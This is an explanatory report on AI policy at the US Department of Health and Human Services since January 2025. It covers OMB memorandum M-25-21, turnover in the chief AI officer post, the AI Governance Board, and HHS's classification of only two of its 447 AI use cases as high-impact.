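# AI policy at the US Department of Health and Human Services after the January 2025 strategic plan

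## The January 2025 plan and the federal rules that changed after it

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the federal department responsible for public health, health care and social services. HHS says it has more than 100 programs and is the largest grant-maker in the federal government. Its agencies, which it calls divisions, carry out most of its work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) pay for care through programs that cover about half of all Americans. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund and conduct biomedical research, and the Indian Health Service treats patients in its own hospitals and clinics. The Administration for Children and Families runs more than 60 programs for families and also serves refugees and children who enter the country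 without a parent.

Artificial intelligence at HHS can affect a drug review, a medical bill, a research grant or a family's benefits. In June 2025, the FDA introduced Elsa, a generative AI tool (one that produces text or other content) that helps its staff digest material such as clinical trial protocols. The same month, CMS announced a trial in six states in which AI helps review whether Medicare should approve certain services before paying for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2025), a short chronology for members of Congress, includes both.

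HHS has published three general documents on AI since January 2025. The first, a long strategic plan, came out on January 10, ten days before Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president. The other two, a compliance plan and an AI Strategy, are both dated September 30, 2025. Between those dates, the White House rewrote the rules that every federal agency must follow when using AI.

### The January plan

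President Biden ordered the January plan in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The secretary of HHS had 90 days to set up an AI Task Force, which then had 365 days to write a strategic plan for the responsible use of AI across the health and human services sector. The required subjects included human oversight of AI output in care and its financing, long-term safety monitoring, discrimination and bias, privacy and security, work with state and local agencies, and the reduction of paperwork. The plan could also include regulation where appropriate. If HHS had used all 90 days to set up the task force, the plan would have been due on January 27, 2025, a week into the next presidency.

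The result, HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health, Human Services* (2025), runs to 198 pages. HHS set itself four goals:

- to catalyze innovation and adoption of AI in health;
- to promote trustworthy development and ethical, responsible use;
- to "democratize" AI technologies and resources, which meant wider access to data, tools and know-how;
- to cultivate a workforce and organizations able to use AI safely.

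Five chapters apply those goals to medical research, the development and safety of medical products, healthcare delivery, human services, and public health. Each covers the people and organizations involved, opportunities, trends, and possible uses with their risks, and ends with an action plan organized by the four goals. Two more chapters cover cybersecurity and HHS's internal operations.

Most of the plan covers what drug companies, hospitals, insurers, universities and states might do with AI, and how HHS could influence them through regulations, grants, guidance and public education. The chapter on healthcare delivery is 34 pages long, while the chapter on internal operations, which covers HHS's own use of AI, is seven. The federal rules that followed deal almost entirely with agencies' own use of AI.

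The plan had no legal force over anyone outside government. HHS said in a disclaimer at the front that the plan did not change or interpret any requirement under the main food, drug and public health statutes, was not formal FDA guidance, and created no rights or obligations for the public.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. That removed the instruction to write HHS's January plan but did not withdraw the plan itself. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under Biden's order. Three days later, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed White House advisers to review all actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order. If an action stood in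 the way of the new policy, the agency's head was to suspend, revise or rescind it, or to propose doing so. The January plan plainly fell within that review.

There is no known record that HHS formally withdrew the January 2025 plan. A Congressional Research Service chronology that begins with the plan and runs to December 2025 mentions no withdrawal, and a copy of the plan remains on an NIH website. But HHS's own AI page, last reviewed on December 4, 2025, presents the new strategy and the department's inventory of AI uses and omits the January plan. The two September documents don't mention it either, and the deputy secretary's letter at the front of the new strategy calls that strategy "version 1.0". The previous deputy secretary's statement in January that "our optimism is tempered with a deep sense of responsibility" does reappear in the compliance plan, without attribution. HHS most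 likely just stopped using the January plan, since it was not binding and there was little to repeal.

### New orders and new memoranda

In Executive Order 14179, Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order contains nothing specific to health, but it set two deadlines that shaped what HHS had to do. Presidential advisers had 180 days to produce a national action plan. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out presidential orders, had 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda, M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI and M-24-18 on their purchases of it.

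OMB issued two memoranda on April 3, 2025, ten days after its March 24 deadline. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) replaced M-24-10 and governs how agencies use and oversee AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers procurement.

The Congressional Research Service sees a general shift in health AI policy, from a focus on reducing risk under Biden to rapid development and adoption under Trump, while Brookings describes the two memoranda as "continuity." Both descriptions are accurate, the first for overall policy and the second for much of what agencies must do. In M-25-21, OMB urged agencies to be "forward-leaning" and remove bureaucratic requirements. It also told them to "retain or designate" a chief AI officer, keep publishing inventories of their AI uses, and apply safeguards where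 AI could seriously affect people. Some of these rules predate Biden, since the first Trump administration had called for agency inventories and risk-based principles.

According to the OECD (2026), the procurement memorandum aims to promote a competitive American market in which agencies are not locked into one vendor, to track performance and risk more closely, and to involve officials from across an agency in purchases. HHS later committed to following the memorandum. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* commits the department to putting privacy and civil rights protections into its contracts and barring vendors from training separate models on HHS data without explicit consent. According to the National Law Review, contractors could expect further detail on AI purchasing from individual agencies by December 29, 2025.

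*America's AI Action Plan* followed in July. It covers health care only briefly, but in it the administration singled out the sector as slow to adopt AI and blamed distrust, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. It proposed a "try-first" culture, a phrase HHS borrowed for its own strategy. On July 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which generally bars agencies, including HHS, from buying large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that incorporate what he called ideological biases.

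### What M-25-21 required, and by when

M-25-21 applies to AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, or that others use on their behalf. It does not cover an agency's regulation of other parties' AI. It also excludes basic and applied research, unless the research aims at a tool for the agency's own use. These exceptions are large for HHS because they leave out the FDA's rules for AI in medical devices and much of the research that NIH funds. Like the January plan, the memorandum gives members of the public no new rights, but it does put firm duties on agencies, which the plan did not.

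OMB attached a deadline to nearly every duty, counted in days from April 3, 2025. The calendar dates below follow from that count.

| Duty | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or name a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) | 60 days | June 2, 2025 |
| Convene an AI Governance Board | 90 days | July 2, 2025 |
| Develop and publish an AI strategy | 180 days | September 30, 2025 |
| Send OMB a compliance plan and publish it | 180 days, then every two years until 2036 | September 30, 2025 |
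| Update policies on IT infrastructure, data, cybersecurity and privacy | 270 days | December 29, 2025 |
| Develop a policy on generative AI | 270 days | December 29, 2025 |
| Document the safeguards for high-impact AI | 365 days | April 3, 2026 |
| Publish a summary of each exemption decision and waiver | 365 days | April 3, 2026 |
| Publish an inventory of AI use cases | At least once a year | Under separate OMB instructions |

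Only the large departments listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, including HHS, must have a governance board and a strategy. The other duties apply to agencies generally, with exceptions for defense and intelligence. OMB used the word "must" for most of the duties, but in the body of the memorandum it wrote only that agencies "should" develop a generative AI policy.

In its strategy, an agency has to name its most important current and planned uses of AI, assess how mature its use of the technology is, and explain how it will improve its infrastructure, data, staff skills, research capacity and risk management. OMB wanted the public to be able to understand the strategy. In the compliance plan, which is narrower, an agency explains how it will comply with M-25-21 or declares that it does not use AI covered by the memorandum and does not expect to.

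Two of the duties rest on acts of Congress, so a new president could not cancel them by revoking an order. The AI in Government Act of 2020 is the basis for the compliance plans, and the Advancing American AI Act is the basis for the yearly inventory. The inventory lists particular applications of AI, called use cases, and HHS reported 271 for fiscal year 2024.

The safeguards apply to high-impact AI, which is roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. If such a system does not meet the required practices, the agency must safely stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer has granted a waiver. Limited pilot programs can also proceed without meeting all the practices if the chief AI officer certifies them.

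### Two documents dated September 30

HHS's two later documents are both dated September 30, the day of the deadline, which was 180 days after April 3.

HHS's documents are inconsistent about when it released its AI Strategy. In a press release of December 4, 2025, HHS (2025) announced that it had "today released" the strategy, which was 65 days after the deadline. But HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), dated September, refers to the strategy as "recently released" and "recently published".

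HHS gave no explanation in the press release. It may have finished both texts in September and released them together in December. HTN's *AI strategy and compliance plan from US Department of Health and Human Services* (2025), a news report of December 9, treats them as a pair and calls the compliance plan "accompanying". Or HHS may have posted the compliance plan on time, expecting that the strategy would already be out. HHS also seems to have written at least part of the compliance plan well before the date on its cover. The plan describes work to be done "throughout the remainder of FY25", but federal fiscal year 2025 ended on September 30, the day HHS issued the document.

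Whether HHS met the deadline for its strategy depends on which part of OMB's memo M-25-21 is applied. The body of the memo gives agencies 180 days to develop a strategy and asks for publication in a separate sentence. The table of deadlines at the end gives them 180 days to "develop and release publicly" the strategy. Under the table's wording, HHS was more than two months late with its strategy, and if the compliance plan also stayed private until December, it was late with both. Other agencies also had trouble. FedScoop, a federal technology news outlet, looked for the documents across 22 agencies and found roughly 20 compliance plans but only 14 strategies.

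The gap also changes how some of the promises read. HHS said in the strategy that it would publish assessments of the maturity of its individual AI uses "later this year". That would have left three months from September, but less than four weeks of the year remained when the strategy became public.

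## Who is responsible for AI at HHS

HHS issued its compliance plan under the name of Clark Minor, its acting chief AI officer, and put Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill in charge of its AI Governance Board. O'Neill had left by the end of February 2026. By late July, HHS's technology leadership page listed neither Minor nor any other chief AI officer. Public records do not clearly show who holds either role today.

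### What the chief AI officer does

In M-25-21, OMB gave each agency's chief AI officer (CAIO) ten duties. Several involve expanding the use of AI, which the CAIO does by promoting it across the agency, advising the agency's head, and giving guidance on staffing and investment. The CAIO also oversees that use by keeping the inventory of AI use cases, helping ensure that the agency's AI complies with the law, and setting up the process for identifying high-impact systems and monitoring how they perform.

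A department as large as HHS must choose a chief AI officer (CAIO) of senior executive rank who can deal regularly with the deputy secretary. It may give the job to an existing official, such as the chief information officer (CIO), if that person has significant expertise in AI. The department must tell OMB within 30 days when the CAIO changes or the post falls vacant, but the memorandum does not require it to tell the public.

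HHS's compliance plan makes the CAIO responsible for coordinating the divisions as they carry out M-25-21. The CAIO also leads continuing work to identify barriers to AI use in areas such as procurement, data sharing, cybersecurity and hiring. HHS plans, for example, to speed up the "authority to operate", the security approval that a federal computer system needs before it goes into service. HHS also expects the CAIO to recruit specialists and make sure that divisions share the code they have written for AI in active use.

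The CAIO's strongest powers concern high-impact AI. After consulting the officials who oversee a system, the CAIO can certify a waiver from the required safeguards, pause the system until its managers fix the problem, or halt it entirely. OMB does not let CAIOs delegate waiver decisions to subordinates. If the position is vacant, a deputy can therefore run the AI program but presumably cannot grant a waiver without being formally named acting CAIO.

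OMB told agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of a use case, preferably officials responsible for its results, so the CAIO does not have to approve every system personally. For example, a Medicare manager could accept the risks of a Medicare tool, while the CAIO tracks high-impact systems across the department.

### Who has held the post

HHS had a chief AI officer (CAIO) for years before the White House required one. Greg Singleton, the last permanent CAIO before the Biden administration required CAIOs to be executives, left the role after that change, according to FedScoop's *HHS names three officials to lead AI, technology and data portfolios*. Micky Tripathi, who headed the department's health IT office, then served as acting CAIO while HHS looked for a replacement.

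That replacement, Meghan Dierks, started on December 30, 2024, three weeks before Trump's inauguration. Dierks had been chief data officer at Komodo Health, a health software company, and a professor at Harvard Medical School. She had also worked at the FDA's medical device center from 2006 to 2009. It is unclear when she left the HHS post.

Politico reported on April 30, 2025, that Peter Bowman-Davis was the new chief AI officer at HHS, citing internal documents and an unnamed department official. HHS listed Bowman-Davis as a senior adviser in the office of Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A department spokesperson declined to comment on personnel matters, according to *HHS taps AI chief* in Becker's Hospital Review, so this account of the appointment relies on Politico's reporting.

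Dille reported for the trade publication MeriTalk that Minor joined HHS as CIO in May 2025 after nearly 12 years at Palantir, a data software company. The earliest dated record of Minor as acting CAIO is HHS's *Contact Us*, a staff page last reviewed on August 15, 2025, so the change came between April 30 and August 15. OMB's deadline for keeping or naming a CAIO was June 2. HHS may well have met it, but these records do not show whether Bowman-Davis or Minor held the post that day.

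HHS still described Minor as "acting" in February 2026, at least six months after he took on the role. OMB did not forbid acting CAIOs.

### The move back to the chief information officer

The post has also moved between offices. Until July 2024, the CAIO, the chief technology officer and the chief data officer were in the same part of HHS as the CIO. HHS then transferred all three to the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets standards for electronic health records and certifies health software. FedScoop reported that HHS placed the AI and data officers in a new office run by the chief technology officer. ONC also took over some cybersecurity work, and its head, Tripathi, also became assistant secretary for technology policy.

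On March 31, 2026, HHS (2026) announced it was reversing the change. The technology, AI and data officers now work alongside one another under the CIO. Minor said having them "together under one roof" would let the department build shared platforms faster and protect its systems better. HHS added that the CIO was already legally responsible for department-wide IT, cybersecurity and data operations.

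Current HHS executives gave a blunter reason in Federal News Network's *HHS CIO regains authority in latest reorganization*, saying that ONC was a poor place to run internal policy because it deals mainly with hospitals, software companies and others outside government. One unnamed HHS source called the mixture of internal and external work "dumb". But some former officials thought the 2024 structure made sense when HHS introduced it.

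The reversal changed less in practice than the announcement suggests, because Minor had been both CIO and acting CAIO since at least August 2025, more than seven months before HHS formally moved the CAIO post. The reorganization added a rule that any separate CAIO HHS appoints will work under the CIO.

ONC kept responsibility for health IT policy, standards and certification, and its head still reports directly to the secretary. HHS also gave ONC the lead in coordinating the use of AI in clinical care, so it works with the doctors, hospitals and software developers who use or build AI for patients. The CAIO coordinates HHS's own use of AI.

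This division roughly matches M-25-21, which covers only agencies' own AI. It is less clear at the Indian Health Service, where a diagnostic tool in a clinic could concern both the CAIO and ONC. Coordination between the two offices also matters to companies and providers. Olsen (2026) reported in June, in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, that the healthcare sector wanted HHS to coordinate its AI strategy across agencies and help evaluate AI tools.

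### Promoting AI while approving exceptions

The CAIO's duties conflict. The administration wants CAIOs to be "change agents and AI advocates", a phrase quoted by the consultancy ML Strategies (2025), but the CAIO also decides when a high-impact system may go without a safeguard. Brookings likewise describes the CAIO as responsible for both enforcing AI policy and promoting the agency's strategy.

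The tension is sharper at HHS because the same person has also been CIO. If the CIO's office bought a tool for department-wide use and one of the safeguards threatened to delay it, the official who wanted the tool to launch on time would also decide whether to waive the safeguard. Minor also had a public stake in adoption because HHS credited him with leading the AI Strategy.

There is still a good case for combining the jobs. A compliance officer with no control over technology could order a division to stop using a system and be ignored. HHS plans to use its authority-to-operate process to keep systems in line with the safeguards, so the CIO's office is a sensible place for someone who must be able to pause those systems. Central control has also long been difficult at HHS. In 2014, its leaders told OMB and members of Congress that giving the CIO authority over all IT projects would not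 work, according to Federal News Network.

Enforcing the rules and encouraging AI use can also support each other, because staff who know what the rules allow may be more willing to try a new tool. While acting CAIO in 2024, Tripathi said he wanted policies in place so that employees would not "shy away from" AI for fear of breaking the rules, according to FedScoop's *Staffing, AI policy top of mind for HHS’s new technology-focused assistant secretary*.

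OMB placed some checks on the CAIO. A waiver requires written reasons, a report to OMB within 30 days and a public summary. Someone who did not help develop the system must also review its impact assessment. But that reviewer works for the same agency, and OMB is pressing agencies to adopt AI faster. Combining the roles to improve coordination seems reasonable if someone senior to the CAIO monitors the exceptions. At HHS, that is mainly the AI Governance Board's job.

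### The AI Governance Board

OMB requires a deputy secretary or an official of equivalent rank to chair the board, with the CAIO as vice-chair. In the compliance plan, HHS named O'Neill to lead the board and the department's division heads to serve on it. HHS said the board would meet at least twice a year and oversee "all major decisions related to AI". A separate group of senior division leaders works on training, deployment and innovation, and the board and the CAIO are to consult it regularly.

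Two meetings a year give the board enough time to set priorities, but not to examine individual cases as they arise. A decision to pause a system that affects patients could hardly wait six months. Unless the board meets more often than HHS promised, the CAIO and the divisions will make most of the important decisions.

HHS also described a narrower membership than OMB required. OMB wanted the board itself to represent the offices responsible for budget, statistics, legal counsel, privacy and civil rights, among others. HHS described a board of division leaders that would "work closely" with senior officials in areas including privacy and civil rights, but did not mention budget, statistics or legal counsel. The actual membership may be broader, but the plan alone does not show that HHS met OMB's requirement.

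The board then lost its chair in February 2026, when O'Neill's dismissal left the deputy secretary's post vacant (Edwards, *Trump Nominates Chris Klomp as HHS Deputy Secretary*, 2026). Klomp, the director of Medicare, had "effectively been running the department since February" (BioCentury, *Klomp consolidates power at HHS, oversees FDA leadership shuffle*, 2026). Trump nominated him as deputy secretary in late June. The Senate Finance Committee approved the nomination on September 24 (Roll Call, *Senate Finance approves Klomp nomination for HHS deputy*, 2026), and there is no known record of a full Senate vote since then.

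It is unclear who has chaired the board since February. OMB's rule would let HHS choose Klomp or another official of equivalent rank without waiting for the Senate. If HHS chose nobody, the most senior officer left would be the vice-chair, who under OMB's rules is the CAIO. The board would then offer little independent check on the CAIO's decisions. HHS did not mention the board when it announced the March reorganization, and it did not promise in the compliance plan to publish minutes or meeting dates. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of whether the board has met twice a year.

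### Turnover in the technology office

The CIO's office had lost much of its staff before it regained responsibility for AI. Former HHS officials cited in Nextgov/FCW's *HHS IT leadership experiences additional shakeup* said in April 2025 that the department had reassigned all of the office's senior executives to the Indian Health Service and laid off roughly half of the office's employees.

The office's leadership changed again in February 2026. Alder reported in *HHS reports changes in deputy IT, artificial intelligence leadership* that Kevin Duvall, the deputy CIO and acting deputy CAIO, no longer appeared on the office's leadership page. David Hong became acting deputy CIO and Arman Sharma became acting deputy CAIO. Acting officials now held seven of the ten roles on the page.

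The divisions had similar gaps. At the time of the March reorganization, the FDA, NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention all had acting CIOs, Federal News Network reported. Minor was the department's tenth CIO in nine years. This turnover weakens the argument for central coordination, because the CAIO needs experienced people in the divisions to find high-impact systems and apply the safeguards. The deadline for applying them, April 3, came three days after HHS announced the reorganization. CMS had a permanent CIO, Patrick Newbold, but he was due to leave on November 27 after two years in the job, according to FedScoop's *Patrick Newbold to depart as top CMS tech official* (2026).

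By late July, Minor appeared to have left too. On July 28, HHS's *OCIO Leadership* (2026) listed Hong as acting CIO and Sharma as deputy CAIO, no longer acting deputy. The chief technology officer's post was vacant, and the page listed no CAIO. Dille reported that Minor was no longer CIO and that HHS had not answered questions about when he left. Jamison's *David Hong Named Acting CIO at HHS After Clark Minor Exit* (2026) also reported his departure.

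Minor, named in an acting capacity, is the last CAIO HHS is known to have had. The latest dated record that gives him that title is the staff directory that Nextgov/FCW viewed in February 2026. In late July the leadership page listed only a deputy for AI, and no successor to Minor is known, so the post may have been vacant. HHS should have told OMB within 30 days if the post changed hands or fell vacant, so OMB may know who, if anyone, held it.

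## How HHS decides which AI systems need extra safeguards

The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard or halt a system when HHS has classified the AI as high-impact. HHS listed 447 AI use cases in its fiscal year 2025 inventory and classified two as high-impact. The safeguards in M-25-21 do not apply to the other 445.

### From inventory entry to high-impact label

A division starts by listing the use case. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list AI they are developing, piloting or using, as well as any they have retired since the last inventory. Agencies should include a use case when in doubt. Twenty common office uses, such as drafting documents or sorting email, go on a separate consolidated list unless the agency finds a particular use to be high-impact.

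The division then checks the use case against 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Many of them cover work that HHS does, including diagnosing and treating patients, allocating care under public insurance, deciding who is eligible for benefits, detecting fraud, and hiring or dismissing federal employees.

Next comes the definition itself. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

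- a person's or organization's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, such as high-value property or classified information.

A system that meets this definition is high-impact even if it falls outside all 15 categories.

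OMB did not define "principal basis", but it told agencies that AI can contribute to a decision in one of the categories without being high-impact, as long as its output is not a principal basis for that decision. It also said that AI can be high-impact even when a human oversees the decision. An agency therefore has to consider how much the employee with the final say relies on the AI.

If an official concludes that a system in a presumed category is not high-impact, the official must notify the CAIO in writing, and the CAIO can reverse the conclusion at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each of these decisions with its justification. If a system is outside the presumed categories, OMB does not require the agency to explain in writing why it did not label the system high-impact.

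### The minimum practices, waivers and pilots

A high-impact system needs seven safeguards, which OMB calls minimum practices. The agency must:

- test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects real use, and plan how to reduce its risks;
- complete an impact assessment before deployment and update it periodically;
- monitor the AI in use for poor performance, security problems and harm to privacy or civil rights;
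- train the people who operate it to interpret its output and manage its risks;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm;
- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the AI.

The impact assessment is the most detailed of these. It covers the system's purpose, expected benefits, data, costs, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It also includes an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

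The CAIO can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The CAIO must recertify each waiver every year. Certified pilots are exempt, but the agency must still apply the practices to them where practicable. An agency must stop using any AI that has neither the safeguards nor an exemption.

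When HHS issued its compliance plan in September 2025, it still had to write its waiver procedure, its metrics for identifying high-impact uses, and its risk practices for systems moving out of the pilot stage. It gave itself until the end of fiscal year 2026 to develop the waiver procedure, almost six months after the April 3, 2026 deadline for applying the safeguards.

HHS had already said in its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) that it would write a waiver procedure and a separate procedure for the minimum practices during fiscal year 2025. No public version of either is known.

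### What changed from the Biden-era rules

M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), used two labels. Rights-impacting AI affected matters such as civil rights, equal opportunity or access to government services, and safety-impacting AI affected matters such as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. A system could be both. M-25-21 merged the labels into one. The phrase "a principal basis" appears in both the old and new definitions.

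Under OMB memo M-24-10, a use was presumed to need safeguards if the AI would "control or significantly influence" a listed activity. M-25-21 limited the presumption to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. An agency can now conclude that the presumption does not apply because the AI's output is not a principal basis.

OMB also shortened the list. M-25-21 omits M-24-10's categories for recommendations about child protection and custody, and for decisions about student aid and access to education, though access to education remains in the general definition.

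Removing a presumption also became easier. Under M-24-10, only the CAIO could do it, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. M-25-21 lets another appropriate official make the decision. The body of the memorandum says the CAIO must give OMB these determinations on request, but its table of deadlines calls for direct reporting.

Several protections for individuals disappeared or became weaker.

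| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Test for significant disparities between demographic groups, reduce harmful ones and keep monitoring | No separate test; the impact assessment and monitoring cover civil rights |
| Notice that AI is in use | Tell people who use a service and are likely to be affected | No requirement |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Tell the person when AI leads to a denial or similar decision | No requirement |
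| Opting out | Offer a human alternative where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Public involvement | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public submit feedback |
| Human review of the system | At least once a year | Periodically, where feasible |

Under M-24-10, the rules on discrimination, adverse decisions, opting out, appeals and consultation covered only rights-impacting AI. The appeal requirement now covers all high-impact AI, a broader category. But appeals are less useful without notice, because a person who loses a benefit may not know that AI played a part. Other laws may still require the agency to give notice of the decision itself. Brookings describes the 2025 memoranda as continuity, which fits the procedure better than these protections.

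### Two high-impact uses out of 447

HHS reported 65% more AI use cases for fiscal year 2025 than the 271 it reported a year earlier. That earlier total was a 66% increase, according to Government Executive's *HHS' 2024 AI use case inventory shows move toward internal chatbots* (2025). The Bipartisan Policy Center found that use cases grew fastest at the FDA, by 148%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*. Use cases rose 87% at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 78% at CMS and 51% at NIH.

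The number of high-impact uses did not grow with the total. In 2024, four HHS entries carried one of the Biden-era labels. The new inventory lists two high-impact uses, less than 0.5% of its entries, and neither was among those four. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* compared HHS's share with 23% at the Department of Homeland Security, 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

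Agencies across the government reported 3,611 AI use cases, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. HHS therefore had about 12% of all use cases but less than 0.5% of the high-impact ones.

Differences in agencies' work explain part of the gap. Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system, while Homeland Security and Justice do the police and immigration work that several of OMB's categories cover. Much of HHS's AI is more ordinary. Its 2024 inventory had more than two dozen generative AI projects meant to help the public deal with the department or help staff find information. NASA labelled only one of its 425 uses high-impact. But HHS also pays for health care, treats patients and looks after children, so it's hard to believe that only two of its 447 uses could seriously affect anyone.

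FedScoop counted 13 more entries that HHS first presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not. If HHS had labelled all 13 as high-impact, its share would have been 3.4%, still far below those of the other three departments. HHS did not presume the remaining 430 or so to be high-impact.

### The refugee office's tools

One of the reversals concerns children's safety. The Office of Refugee Resettlement, part of the Administration for Children and Families, looks after children who arrive in the country without a parent. After releasing a child from its care, the office may receive a "notice of concern", a form with information about the child's safety. It received hundreds of these forms a day and had a backlog. HHS linked the backlog to a staff shortage on the team that handles child abuse and neglect.

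In 2024, HHS planned to use AI to turn the text of each notice of concern into structured data and to recommend which notices staff should review first, according to the department's *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions*. The tool used commercial language models inside a Palantir system. The developers wrote its prompts using made-up notices, and staff then tested it on real ones. HHS labelled the tool safety-impacting, even though it said the AI would not make decisions.

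The 2025 inventory has a similar entry under a new title, "Structuring Notice of Concern Data". HHS now describes the AI as extracting information and checking whether the forms are complete, and doesn't mention priorities. It is unclear whether HHS removed that function, replaced the tool or only changed the description.

HHS presumed the 2025 version to be high-impact, although M-25-21 no longer has a child protection category and it is unclear which category HHS applied. HHS then determined that the tool did not meet the definition because it was "narrowly focused" on extracting data and its output was not a principal basis for a decision.

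The distinction between ranking and extracting makes sense. If staff work through notices in an order set by AI, the AI largely determines which child gets attention first, even if a person reads every form. Its output would then be a principal basis for an important decision. If the AI only copies facts into a database and staff still read the full notice, its output probably isn't a principal basis. But a team with a large backlog might read only the extracted data, and then a missed detail could delay help for a child in danger. HHS's brief explanation does not address this risk. Once HHS had decided against the high-impact label, M-25-21 no longer required it to test the tool, assess its impact or monitor it.

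HHS's treatment of a second tool from the same office is harder to explain. When US Customs and Border Protection separates a child from a parent, a legal settlement requires it to send the office certain information. In 2024, the tool was to extract that information and flag missing items before a final review by staff, according to HHS's *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information*. HHS labelled the tool safety-impacting. The 2025 entry describes much the same job, but HHS now says the output is not a principal basis for a decision. HHS may have been overcautious in 2024, or it may have become more lenient in 2025.

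### The "principal basis" argument

Both entries that got the high-impact label involve checking identities. The refugee office plans to use computer vision to verify the identities of adults who apply to sponsor a child. HHS describes the output as "confirmation that person A is person A". The other entry is iVeri-Fi, a CMS system that will "make the adjudication decision" using rules for verifying identity remotely. FedScoop could not tell from the entry what that decision was.

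In both cases the AI's output comes close to a judgment about a person, whereas the refugee office's other tools prepare information for staff. HHS may be reserving the label for AI whose output is effectively the decision. If so, it is reading OMB's wording too narrowly, because OMB wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the only basis".

Two tools at the Health Resources and Services Administration, an HHS division, show the problem more clearly. One would use generative AI to read essays from applicants for health service and nursing scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". The other would review documents that determine whether a workplace is eligible to employ members of those programs. Both had a Biden-era label in 2024, but in 2025 HHS did not even presume them to be high-impact. Both are still in development, and HHS could reclassify them before using them. But if staff give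 less attention to low-scoring essays, the AI's score would be a principal basis for deciding who gets a scholarship, and OMB's definition of high-impact AI includes access to education.

The Administration for Children and Families has also deployed two Palantir tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programs, according to FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'*. Neither tool is labeled high-impact. Whether they should be depends on how closely staff check the results before changing a job or ending a grant.

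Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that HHS seemed to be using "principal basis" as a workaround, and questioned whether this reading was "faithful" or "opportunistic." Anex-Ries noted that the justifications were only two sentences long. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said outsiders could not check agencies' exceptions without a fuller account of the analysis. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution was surprised by the low number because the definition explicitly includes human health and safety. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions, so its only known defense is the short reasons in the inventory.

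OMB's wording supports HHS's position on tools that only extract data, provided staff use them as described, but not leaving out the scholarship scoring tool if staff rely on its scores. The argument over "principal basis" has mostly concerned the 13 reversals, but the bigger question is how HHS handled the roughly 430 entries for which OMB required no written explanation.

### What the inventory leaves out

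Wirtschafter said HHS's inventory was among the more detailed that agencies published for 2025 in describing what each tool does and the problem it should solve. But HHS said where to find the privacy impact assessment for only one entry. The law requires agencies to prepare and publish these assessments for technology that collects personal information. FedScoop reported that for the other entries, HHS gave no link or said the assessment was forthcoming or not public.

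HHS also left out the identification codes it had given each use case in 2024. OMB allowed agencies to remove the codes from public inventories, but without them readers can't reliably tell a renamed tool from a new one, as with the notice-of-concern system. The inventory also omitted Grok, the xAI chatbot that HHS's RealFood.gov website sends visitors to for health questions.

The trade publication HealthLeaders noted that HHS's data lacked answers to questions about monitoring, appeals and public feedback. The answers are missing because OMB requires them only for fully deployed high-impact systems, and HHS listed both of its high-impact systems as pre-deployment.

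### The April 2026 deadline

In its compliance plan, HHS promised that if a high-impact tool lacked the minimum practices on April 3, 2026, divisions would stop using it until it complied. HHS had made nearly the same promise under M-24-10, with a deadline of December 1, 2024.

There is no public sign of what HHS did when the deadline came. In June 2026, the department's inventory page still carried a review date of January 29 and listed no waiver summaries, which were also due by April 3. Its main AI page, last reviewed in December 2025, did not mention waivers either. An agency with no active waivers or determinations must say so publicly. HHS had at least 13 determinations and may regard the short reasons for them in its inventory as the required summaries, but it appears to have published nothing about waivers.

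HHS may have had very little to do by the deadline, since neither of its high-impact systems was officially in use. But although iVeri-Fi is listed as in pre-deployment, according to its entry a contractor began using it in 2024 and it is already part of a CMS system for eligibility workers. If CMS was using iVeri-Fi on April 3, it had to have the safeguards in place, get an exemption or turn the AI off. HHS has not said publicly which of these happened.

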